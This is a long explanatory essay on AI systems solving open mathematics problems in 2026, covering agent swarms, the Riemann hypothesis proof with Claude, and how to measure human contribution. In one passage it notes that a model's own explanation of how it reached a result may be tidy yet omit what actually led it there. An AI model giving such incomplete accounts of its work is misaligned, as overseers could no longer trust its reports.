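In a later project, an agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost per problem tried, each solution cost around $10,000. The same agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, or 9%. OpenAI's rate in October was about the same, but most of these conjectures are far less famous than the problems on OpenAI's list, so the similar rates aren't evidence that the systems are equally good.

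### How one agent can come to replace many

The number of agents a problem needs depends on the model. If a better model raises *p* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the average number of attempts needed falls from 10,000 to ten. But the October release doesn't show that one agent can now do what 10,000 did in September, because the problems were different.

Small improvements can have large effects when a proof has many steps. In the earlier example of a proof with ten lemmas, an agent with a 1 in 4 chance at each one succeeded about once in a million attempts. If a new model has a 3 in 4 chance with each lemma, the chance of proving all ten in a row becomes

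(3/4)^10 ≈ 5.6%

Tripling the model's chance of proving each lemma makes it about 59,000 times as likely to complete the proof in one attempt. A single agent can now complete a proof in a few dozen tries that previously needed a group with a shared store of lemmas.

#### Training on what a search finds

The results of a search can be used to train a better model. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early example, a model that wrote Lean proofs for problems from school competitions. The model searched for proofs of many statements, and Lean rejected the invalid proofs. OpenAI then trained the model on the proofs that passed and repeated the search. With each round, the model could prove somewhat harder statements, and those proofs became new training material.

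This method is called expert iteration. The paper on the 2022 system, quoted in *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, reports that expert iteration did much better than search alone with the same amount of computing. It works best when the statements vary in difficulty, so that some are always just beyond what the model can already prove.

A large search can give ordinary reinforcement learning a starting point it would otherwise lack. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a training batch of eight attempts almost never contains a correct proof, but a search with 10,000 attempts probably does. If training on that proof and others like it raises *p* to 1 in 100, about one batch in 13 contains a correct proof, and ordinary training can take over.

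Agent groups can also supply training material. A group's final proof is a single text, even if hundreds of agents contributed lemmas to it. A developer can train the next model to write such texts from beginning to end, so a single agent running that model may be enough to produce a similar proof.

Board games are the classic precedent. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead from them, running about 800 simulations per move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better training data.

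DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, with and without search. With search, the program was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Without search, choosing moves from the network's initial output alone, it was rated 3,055. This was almost as strong as the complete program that had beaten the European Go champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 and relied on heavy search. Training had given the network much of the skill that the earlier program got from search, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

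Training is harder to set up in mathematics than in Go. A Go game always ends with a clear result, and a program can play any number of games. For research problems, a developer needs a supply of interesting statements at the right level and a reliable way to check proofs. Lean helps with the checking but doesn't supply the statements. OpenAI didn't say in its October announcement whether the model had been trained on anything the September agents wrote.

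#### When the solution is already public

A published proof can reduce the number of agents needed to prove a theorem again without making the model any better at research. Later models may be trained on the Navier–Stokes proof, and agents with internet access can look it up. If one of them proves the theorem from a single prompt in 2027, it may only be reproducing the published proof. Even without the proof, knowing which of the four official statements to aim for helps. The same applies to the 372 problems in the October release, which can no longer serve as open problems for models trained after it.

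This makes some claims about single attempts hard to interpret. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats, as unconfirmed, a report that a model known as Astra solved the unit distance problem in about 48% of single attempts, without Lean or a special scaffold. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane. If the report is true, five attempts would be enough 96% of the time, so solving the problem would not require a group of thousands of agents. But the figure would be much weaker evidence of capability if Astra's training data included a solution.

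### Matrix multiplication and exotic spheres

Two later results from OpenAI are as striking as the Navier–Stokes proof, but there is much less public information about how the company got them.

The first result concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers, called matrices. With the method taught in schools, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by eight. Better methods had reduced this factor to about 5.2. One of the papers in the October release reduces it to about 4.8, because the number of steps grows roughly as n^(9/4) for matrices with *n* rows. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers have since proved this result again and that OpenAI followed the paper on November 24 with a proof that no method can do better.

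Since the faster method was in the October release, it probably came from one agent and one prompt, although OpenAI's "almost all" allows for exceptions. The November proof is separate work. By then, the October paper had supplied the number to aim for, an advantage when many experts expected the answer to be 2. There seems to be no public figure for how many agents, attempts or tokens the November proof took.

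The December result answers a question mathematicians had long wondered about, whether exotic spheres exist in four dimensions. An exotic sphere can be stretched and bent into an ordinary one, but never without leaving a kink or crease. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers, dated December 4, in which an internal OpenAI model shows that such spheres do exist in four dimensions. Lean has checked the main result. As with the November proof, the number of agents and the cost don't seem to be public, so the result could have come from one agent in an afternoon or from thousands over several weeks.

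## What people contribute during the work

For most of the October results, OpenAI's staff sent one prompt and then only had to check the output. Other 2026 results took days or weeks of human attention. The term "human guidance" is too vague for comparing these results, because it covers at least seven different contributions.

| Contribution | What the model gains | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
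| Choosing the problem | a target worth the cost | an expert, a rumour or a list of open problems |
| Framing it | a precise statement to prove or disprove | usually an expert |
| Suggesting a method | a much smaller range of approaches to search | usually an expert |
| Redirecting | less time lost on a failing approach | an expert, sometimes a reviewer agent |
| Encouraging | more time on the problem | anyone, or a timer |
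| Recognising a promising fragment | something to keep from a failed attempt | an expert, sometimes a reviewer agent |
| Checking | a reason for others to trust the result | an expert or Lean |

The last column affects what we can infer about the model from a person's contribution. If the model needed someone to write "keep going" twenty times, that person was necessary but easy to replace, whereas only a handful of people might have been able to tell it which part of number theory to try.

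A person can make several contributions with one message. When OpenAI's staff passed findings between agent groups during the Navier–Stokes run, they were both recognising promising fragments and redirecting the groups.

### Encouragement from a non-mathematician

In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, all of the zeta function's important zeros lie on a single line, and mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised that record to 67.2%.

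Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes two sessions. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

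Only two of the 60 subagents developed the key ideas. Another 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 looked for new ideas and found none, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, somewhat more than the highest estimate for an average October result. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 4,200 times as many.

Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism, which it may have learned from training texts about how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. Claude was still pessimistic in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it gave the hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being resolved within a 40-day window, around the time the proof appeared.

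A model may stop early if it predicts it will fail, so encouragement mainly leads to more attempts and longer chains of reasoning. The encouragement contains no mathematics, and a simple program could send the same messages. In another case that summer, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, after a prompt that already included similar encouragement.

Sumner's decision to continue after 650 failures may have mattered more than the wording. Someone with a fixed budget could reasonably have stopped there.

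Sumner chose the Riemann hypothesis as the target, but Claude's result was about something else. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American there is "no pathway" from approaches like this one to the hypothesis. So Claude also had to recognise that a by-product of a failed attempt was worth keeping. It offered to write a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked it, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude worked with another employee on a Lean version.

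The result relied on a lot of human mathematics, even though people guided Claude only lightly during the work. Claude combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with a recent series of papers that had made an older technique work without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Other people had proved most of what Claude needed, but apparently nobody had combined these results in this way.

### Redirecting the model and rescuing a failed proof

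Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, guided a model more actively. He was working on unclonable encryption, which hides a message in a quantum state so that nobody can split it into two versions that both reveal the message once the key is known. Researchers wanted a scheme that was efficient and didn't rely on unproved assumptions. Ragavan had tried and failed to find one a couple of years earlier.

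Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how Ragavan used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI system that coordinates four agents by default. The system worked in two-hour stretches, and after each one he checked its progress and redirected it if necessary. After several rounds it had produced a proof that he believed and a rough draft, which he cleaned up and reorganised.

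Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, two professors at the University of California, submitted a proof of the same result on the same day as Ragavan, a little over three hours before him. They ran the same model in a scaffold built at UCLA that helps models propose and criticise solutions, instead of steering it through successive rounds as Ragavan had.

This comparison is unusually good evidence about redirection because both teams used the same model on the same problem. Ragavan's corrections every two hours were evidently one way to get a proof, and a scaffold could replace them. The comparison doesn't show that the model could have succeeded without either. It also doesn't show what would have happened without experts, because both teams knew why the problem mattered and could judge a proof of it.

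Both teams also benefited from someone else's choice of problem. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month. Just before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first proposed scheme elsewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and her collaborators had published essentially the same one earlier in the year, so the new contribution was the proof that the construction was secure enough. "You kind of feel like you gave it on a silver platter," Broadbent said.

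Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, repaired a proof that an AI system had rejected. He was using the AI co-mathematician, the Google DeepMind system described earlier, on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. Zheng and colleagues report that the system wrote a proof and one of its reviewer agents found a gap. Lackenby saw that the strategy was good and knew how to fill the gap.

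The reviewer agent was right that the proof was incomplete, but a checker that only accepts or rejects would have discarded a nearly finished solution. Ernest Ryu made the same kind of contribution in 2025 when he kept the correct parts of ChatGPT's wrong proofs. This requires more than checking, because the person has to judge what a failed argument could be developed into.

### The Riemann hypothesis

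On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that several independently written checkers accepted the code within two days. By then the communities that maintain Lean and its library had declared "full confidence" in the proof.

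#### Which ideas came from whom

The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Suppose there are *N* solutions. Stepanov's approach is to build a polynomial of degree *d* that has a zero at every solution, and to make each of these zeros count *m* times. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so

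N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

The number *m* is called the multiplicity, and a larger *m* gives a tighter limit on the number of solutions. Mathematicians usually detect a repeated zero by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers can't be differentiated this way, so mathematicians had no obvious counterpart to multiplicity when they turned to the ordinary primes.

The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, a standard construction that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. In the passages of the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes the division of labour like this:

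- Alpöge had the pair working on a way to combine two ideas from a toy setting, meaning a simpler version of the problem.
- He then guided them to the right situation in the full problem, one analogous to the toy setting.
- The ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts".
- Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, it proposed √X links, or 1,000 links if *X* is a million.
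- Claude supplied tens of other steps that Alpöge found similarly astonishing, and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

It is less clear who first thought of the chain. Maier says Alpöge credits it to Claude. But in the quoted passage, Alpöge writes "us" when he introduces the chain and names Claude only when he discusses its length. If Alpöge proposed the chain, he supplied the central method. If Claude did, Alpöge's main contribution was getting Claude to the point where it could find such a method.

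The proof may also have built on a result from another company's AI. The note's timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced that result, which Alpöge calls the Stepanov determinant, and ends 41 days later, on November 16, with the finished proof.

There seems to be no public figure for how many agents, attempts or tokens the proof took. Its seventeen million lines of code suggest a great deal of computing, but the length is a poor guide to how hard the search was. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted versions of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. The shorter one is less than half a percent of the original length.

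#### How much Alpöge mattered

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. He points to Alpöge's extensive guidance and quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who wrote that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* more cautiously says that this result, unlike other recent ones, "seems to have required" its human guide's expertise.

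Marcus also argues that an AI with general human-level ability would not have needed a mathematician to guide the process. His argument assumes that Claude needed Alpöge's guidance, but the undisputed fact that Alpöge guided the work doesn't establish this.

Two earlier failures are better evidence for his view. In August, Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis with only Sumner's encouragement, and in September OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium problem, including this one. Neither attempt led to a proof. But both used older models and could not draw on the October results, so Alpöge's guidance was only one of several things that had changed by November.

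On the other side, Alpöge writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He is therefore unlikely to have supplied the details of those parts, although he may have suggested where to look for them. This makes it hard to describe Claude as an assistant that carried out his plan.

Alpöge probably contributed most at the beginning, by choosing the toy setting and the analogy. Those choices ruled out a huge number of other approaches, and Claude then did most of the work on the one that remained. It is unclear whether Claude would have found that approach by itself with a hundred times the budget, or how many other number theorists could have pointed Claude to it.

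### Navier–Stokes without an outside force

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted another major result on the same day, a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even if no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's September proof had required a force. They also released a readable proof, with Matei Coiculescu, of blow-up for the Euler equations without a force.

Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a strategy experts had thought might work. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The method came largely from earlier human research, and much of the remaining work was finding a good enough approximation and controlling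 its errors.

The theorem has a Lean proof, but the written version still needs work. Tao calls the paper "technically human-readable" and finds its strategy broadly clear, but says it is not yet a properly written proof. The Lean code alone can't fill the gaps in the prose, because the two may use different arguments. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a guide to the first reactions, cites a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September result.

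Tao says only that the pair used AI heavily. Without a breakdown like the one in Alpöge's note on the Riemann hypothesis, we can't tell whether they chose the strategy and left the rest to the model, or worked through the estimates with it.

### Grading autonomy

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), by Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for comparing such cases. It gives each result a letter for autonomy and a number for importance. H means the work is mainly human, C means people and AI both contributed substantially, and A means the AI worked essentially on its own. The numbers run from 0 for negligible novelty, through 2 for publishable research, to 4 for a landmark breakthrough.

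The table applies the scale to the cases above. The grades are judgements based on the public accounts, and other people might well grade some cases differently.

| Result | Source of the main method | Human input during the work | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta-function record | Claude | encouragement | A2 or A3 |
| Unclonable encryption, Ananth and Sahai | the model, in a scaffold | refining the proof | C2, close to A2 |
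| Unclonable encryption, Ragavan | the model | redirection every two hours | C2 |
| Kourovka Notebook question, Lackenby | the AI co-mathematician | filling a gap in a rejected proof | C2 |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | an expected strategy | no breakdown available | C4 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | choosing the toy setting and the analogy | C4 |

OpenAI's September proof would fall between A4 and C4, because of the findings that staff passed between groups.

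The letter C covers too much, since it applies both to Ananth and Sahai, who mostly refined and verified what the model wrote, and to Alpöge, who chose the direction of the search. Recording each of the seven contributions separately would take more space but lose less information. Feng and colleagues partly do this by also proposing "human-AI interaction cards", which would document the important exchanges behind a result.

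Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand, according to Quanta Magazine. The zeta-function record involved less human guidance than the Riemann proof but would rank higher on understanding. Anthropic's mathematicians understood the August argument well enough to write a shorter version for experts, although no mathematician had guided the work. Alpöge guided the Riemann work and can't yet explain the proof from end to end.

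### How far to trust participants' accounts

Nearly everything known about these divisions of labour comes from people who took part or from their employers, and some of them have reasons to play down the human share. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and a proof in which Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled" is better advertising than one in which an expert had to correct it. The announcement came one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though in the note Alpöge calls the cynical interpretation of this timing false.

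His style is another reason not to rely on the exact wording. The note says that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later called the figure "a joke", and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) says it is unclear whether he meant that either. Quanta Magazine reports that the note's broad arguments don't make sense to experts, so they cannot yet check the account against the mathematics.

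Other authors have reasons to exaggerate their own part. A student who needs a job, for example, has a reason to leave out the model's contribution. About half of new mathematics papers disclose that AI contributed. Johannes Schmitt, a coauthor of a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta that some authors aren't truthful about AI's contribution. He mentioned long, technical manuscripts outside the authors' main fields, with no mention of AI but typical signs of bad AI writing.

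Even honest participants can misjudge what they contributed. An expert may dismiss five bad suggestions in a minute and not count this as a contribution, although a novice would have spent a week on each. People can just as easily overestimate their part. Someone who makes ten suggestions may remember the one that worked and forget that the model was already taking that approach.

Even the record of the earlier research behind a result can change quickly. Anthropic's first account of the zeta-function result, dated August 10, named four mathematicians whose recent papers Claude had built on. Three days later, Anthropic published a version that put a fifth, Aryan, ahead of them. The omission need not have been deliberate, but a reader of the first version would not have known all the mathematicians whose work Claude had used.

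Transcripts are better evidence of what people contributed than memories are. Anthropic published detailed transcripts of the zeta-function sessions, so outsiders can check whether people gave Claude mathematical hints as well as encouragement. It also published Claude's own explanation of how it reached the result, which deserves less weight because a model can give a tidy explanation that omits what led it there. Nothing comparable to these August transcripts seems to be public for the Riemann proof.

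### Removing the human input

A transcript can show what a person said but not what would have happened without them. Finding that out would require running the same model on the same problem again without the human input. A second test would replace the expert with a non-expert. If the results were about as good, the model needed someone to reply or keep prompting it rather than expertise.

The test works best on one message at a time. Suppose Alpöge sent Claude 200 messages in their conversation. A researcher could copy the conversation up to just before Alpöge named the right analogy, replace that message with "keep going", and let the model continue. Repeating this many times from the same point would give a success rate without the hint, to compare with the rate when the hint stays in. Doing the same at other points would show which messages made a difference.

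We would learn little from a single rerun. Even if ten unguided runs all failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 26%, since a model with that rate fails ten times in a row about one time in 20. The model and its library would also have to predate the result, as with a rerun of the Navier–Stokes search.

No full trial of this kind seems to be public for any of these results, but several comparisons come close:

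- Ragavan's proof and the one by Ananth and Sahai compare redirection by a person with a scaffold. There was no run without either.
- Sumner was a non-expert in the expert's place, but no expert guided the same model through the same task for comparison.
- Anthropic's second formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem ran without a researcher directing the agents. Much of the planning was still there, in the form of 59 milestones.
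- The second round of First Proof allowed no human help, but nobody tried the same ten problems with help.

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, so it also offers a comparison. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft. One unfinished manuscript can't show what experts could have achieved without AI, especially as Vakil had planned to release it a year later.

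The zeta-function result would be the easiest to test properly. At the public price of OpenAI's Astra, the 31 million tokens would cost about $1,550. Twenty runs with Sumner's encouragement and twenty without would cost roughly $62,000. Another twenty with a number theorist in Sumner's place would add $31,000, plus the number theorist's time.

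## Whether search at this scale differs from insight, and many copies from one mind

However much people helped with the 2026 results, the agents did most of the writing, but there is little agreement about how to describe what they did. Some people see insight where others see a very large search, and 10,000 copies of one model could count as many minds or one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes like these to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more data about AI won't settle everything, though we can check some of the claims because they are about quantities.

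### How much a choice among attempts can add

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of *N* supplies at most log₂ *N* bits. Picking the best of 10,000 complete attempts therefore supplies at most

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits

If there are *m* stages, and someone picks the best of 10,000 continuations at each, the picks supply up to 13.3 × *m* bits.

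A long proof contains far more information than choosing among many attempts can supply. With 100,000 possible tokens at each position, a text of 5,000 tokens contains about 83,000 bits. Much of that is spelling, grammar and routine notation, and many different texts would prove the same theorem. But even if only one bit per token has to be right, the proof needs 5,000 bits. Choosing among 10,000 attempts supplies about 13 of them, and the model supplies the rest when it writes the attempts.

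The success rate of a single attempt, *p*, leads to the same conclusion. Selection has to supply about log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is about 13 bits if *p* is 1 in 10,000 and 1 bit if *p* is 1 in 2. On this measure, the able-mind and mass-trial accounts differ by about 12 bits out of several thousand.

Selection in stages could in theory supply all 5,000 bits. It would take about 376 stages, each adding some 13 tokens. Writing 10,000 continuations at every stage would use only 50 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the Navier–Stokes budget. But a judge would have to recognize which of 10,000 fragments, each about ten words long, leads to a proof, and a judge that good would make the agents almost unnecessary.

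So most of the information in a solution must come from the model's proposals. But bits measure how improbable a choice is, not how much it matters. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits but doesn't express an idea. Telling a chess grandmaster only that a winning move exists may convey a single bit, yet that can decide the game.

Suppose a model can list 1,000 plausible approaches to a problem and carry out any of them competently, but can't tell which one will work. Identifying the right one takes about ten bits, which 10,000 attempts can easily supply. A mathematician reading the finished proof might say that this choice was the insight and the other few thousand bits were technique. The calculation rules out blind enumeration, but it doesn't show whether the search found the decisive idea.

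### Insight as search

Henri Poincaré thought people find ideas by selection too. In *Science and Method* (1908), he recalled that a key idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, while his mind was on other things. He supposed that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations of ideas, and that those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty tend to reach consciousness. Jacques Hadamard developed this account in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), drawing on what other mathematicians told him about their work.

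Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw put the idea into a program in the mid-1950s. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. It worked backwards from each theorem, using rules of thumb to skip most of the possible steps. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and Simon described thinking as a search through a space of possibilities, in which much of the skill is knowing which ones to ignore.

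The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in a 1960 paper, arguing that all real gains in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention", much as in biological evolution. By "blind" he meant that whoever produces a variation can't yet know whether it will work, not that variations are random.

If these accounts are right, the search recorded in a group of agents' logs is the same kind of process that happens unseen in a mathematician's brain, so "it was only search" is no objection to the result.

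The word "blind" fits badly, though, because a model's attempts are thousands of bits better than chance, and an expert's first ideas are also much better than random ones. Campbell answered that such foresight comes from earlier rounds of trial and selection. That is only loosely true of a language model, because training calculates which way to adjust the model's parameters instead of trying changes blindly. But the mathematics in the training data came from centuries of human trial and error.

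Gestalt psychologists raised a different objection, that insight changes how a person sees the problem. Suppose two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and someone has to work out whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. They could try one arrangement after another and keep failing without learning why, but they can settle the question in a moment by thinking about the colours. Every domino covers one black and one white square. The missing corners are the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover them all.

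Craig Kaplan and Simon replied in *In Search of Insight* (1990) that people search here too, among different ways of representing the problem. In their experiments, people found the answer sooner when labels on the squares drew attention to the pairing. This is a reasonable defence, but if choosing a representation, an analogy or a method counts as search, then nearly all thinking does, and the claim that AI "only searches" no longer distinguishes it from people.

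Searches still differ in how well they are guided. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them with a formula that people had largely written and tuned. At that speed, it would take 11 minutes to examine as many positions as the Navier–Stokes agents wrote tokens in their whole effort. Positions and tokens aren't equivalent units, though. Deep Blue did a little work on each position, while a large language model does billions of calculations to choose one token.

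### A nose for progress

The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks the important difference is how people and models prune a search. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he guessed that models draw on wide knowledge and try many ideas until they get lucky. Good mathematicians have a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere, so they can ignore most of the possibilities.

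Pruning matters more as proofs get longer. Suppose a proof requires 20 choices in a row, with three plausible options at each. There are then about 3.5 billion paths. If better judgement reduces the options to two at each step, there are about a million. Without this modest improvement in judgement, searching every path in the same time would take more than 3,000 times as many agents.

Gowers's evidence was mostly his own conversations with ChatGPT. It often proposed approaches that looked promising until he thought about them carefully. It also claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one, which he found encouraging until it had happened five times without real progress. He gave two reasons why models might not develop a nose for promising approaches on their own. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models get few examples of mathematicians abandoning an idea. And a machine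 that can explore thousands of dead ends has less need to learn to avoid them. He suggested penalising models for dead ends during training, but he also expected them to overcome the problem quite soon, perhaps without special measures. He was writing in August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the blogger vzocca makes a stronger claim, that a language model can't aim at truth. The essay is about an OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in May 2026. According to vzocca, the model recombines fragments of its training text without any sense of whether the result is true, and we call that result a discovery if it happens to be true and a hallucination if it doesn't. On this view, the judgement came entirely from the nine mathematicians who checked the proof.

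The bits calculation counts against the strong version of this claim. A process insensitive to validity would almost never produce a long valid argument, even in thousands of attempts. The essay itself says the hardest fact for its case is that the model first produced the proof in a single pass. vzocca answers that producing a truth is different from recognising one, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other passes failed.

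The weaker claim, that models are poor judges of their own work, has more support. In Google DeepMind's search through the Erdős problems, most of the answers that passed the AI checker were seriously wrong. But the Navier–Stokes agents reached their proof without a Lean check of the whole argument, so by September 2026 either the judging had improved or the system compensated for its weakness.

### Human failures that nobody counts

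Critics of AI companies often ask, fairly, how many failed attempts lie behind a success, and the companies sometimes give a partial answer. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. But nobody knows how many mathematicians tried the unit distance problem and gave up, because people don't usually publish their failed attempts.

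This affects comparisons of human and AI effort. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, uses the labour behind an average paper, about 0.37 years of full-time research, as a rough lower bound on the labour behind a human solution to a famous problem. That leaves out the work of everyone who tried before. It would be fairer to compare a group of 10,000 agents with all the mathematicians who have worked on the problem.

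In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and 34 involved four or more.

These numbers look rather like the product of many separate attempts. If a large number of people each have a small chance of making a discovery, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. In that distribution, with an average of μ discoverers,

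triple discoveries ÷ double discoveries = μ/3

Merton's figures give 51 ÷ 179 ≈ 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. At that average, one person makes the discovery 36% of the time, two or more people make it 21% of the time, and everyone misses it 43% of the time. I would treat these percentages as an illustration, because historians are more likely to notice a discovery that several people fought over, and scientists who read the same journals aren't independent. Still, the calculation suggests that human science also depends on having many people try.

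Merton's account leaves room for individual talent. He found that a considerable number of other people had, between them, also made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries. He considered a genius to be someone who does alone what would otherwise take many scientists.

A field of mathematicians also gets more from its failures than a batch of separate attempts does. Work on Fermat's Last Theorem helped build algebraic number theory long before anyone proved the theorem. An AI company's failed attempts could also be useful to others, but most remain in its logs.

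AI has also produced multiple discoveries, where separate teams reach the same result, such as the two proofs about unclonable encryption. Both teams had used the same model, so the coincidence may only show that the model could find the result, rather than that the field was ready for it, as Merton might have concluded.

### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

In the summer of 2026, a popular argument for the mass-trial view was that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains the idea's appeal. A proof has to cover every case, but a counterexample is a single object, so a searcher can keep guessing until one turns up.

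Gowers noted that nearly all the most famous problems language models had solved up to then were settled by examples or counterexamples, among them the Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance conjecture. Claude found the Jacobian counterexample, which was then quick to check. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) thought the model had combined a learned intuition with a large computer search.

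Larger samples don't show the same pattern. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them, then looked at those solved since May 2026. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the problems that people had solved over the previous decade. Disproofs of every kind made up a third of both groups.

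Binder's table lists 95 of the top 300 problems as resolved since May, and a fifth of those, about 19, are counterexamples. At the human rate we would expect about 24, and a difference of five could easily be chance. The data give no sign that AI favours counterexamples, but they aren't strong evidence that it avoids them.

It is also hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Gowers compares two results:

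- Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.
- Efim Gluskin proved that in every dimension there are two spaces of a certain kind that differ from each other about as much as such spaces can.

Both results have the same logical form, since each asserts that for every number *n* something exists. Yet mathematicians call Vinogradov's a theorem and Gluskin's an example. The difference is that Gluskin's difficulty lay in finding two strange spaces, while nobody would call Vinogradov's three primes strange.

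Even a clean count wouldn't measure how much searching went on. Proving a general theorem often involves searching too, for instance for a stronger statement that makes the proof work. And finding an example can take a lot of judgement. A mathematician may start by proving things about an unspecified object, with each step narrowing down what the object must be like. We can therefore infer little about how a result was found from its classification as an example. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof establishes that one badly behaved flow exists, and it takes 166 pages.

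### New ideas or new combinations

Mathematicians who have read the proofs can judge originality more directly. Their verdicts vary, partly because the models improved during 2026. Castelvecchi wrote in *Nature* on May 21 that AI systems were "still mostly rehashing" techniques from the literature (*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, 2026).

OpenAI had announced the unit distance result the day before. Erdős had conjectured that a carefully scaled square grid gives close to the largest possible number of pairs of points one unit apart. The model found arrangements that have many more such pairs when the number of points, *n*, is large. The number of pairs grows at least as fast as *n* to a fixed power above 1, and Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that the power can be about 1.014.

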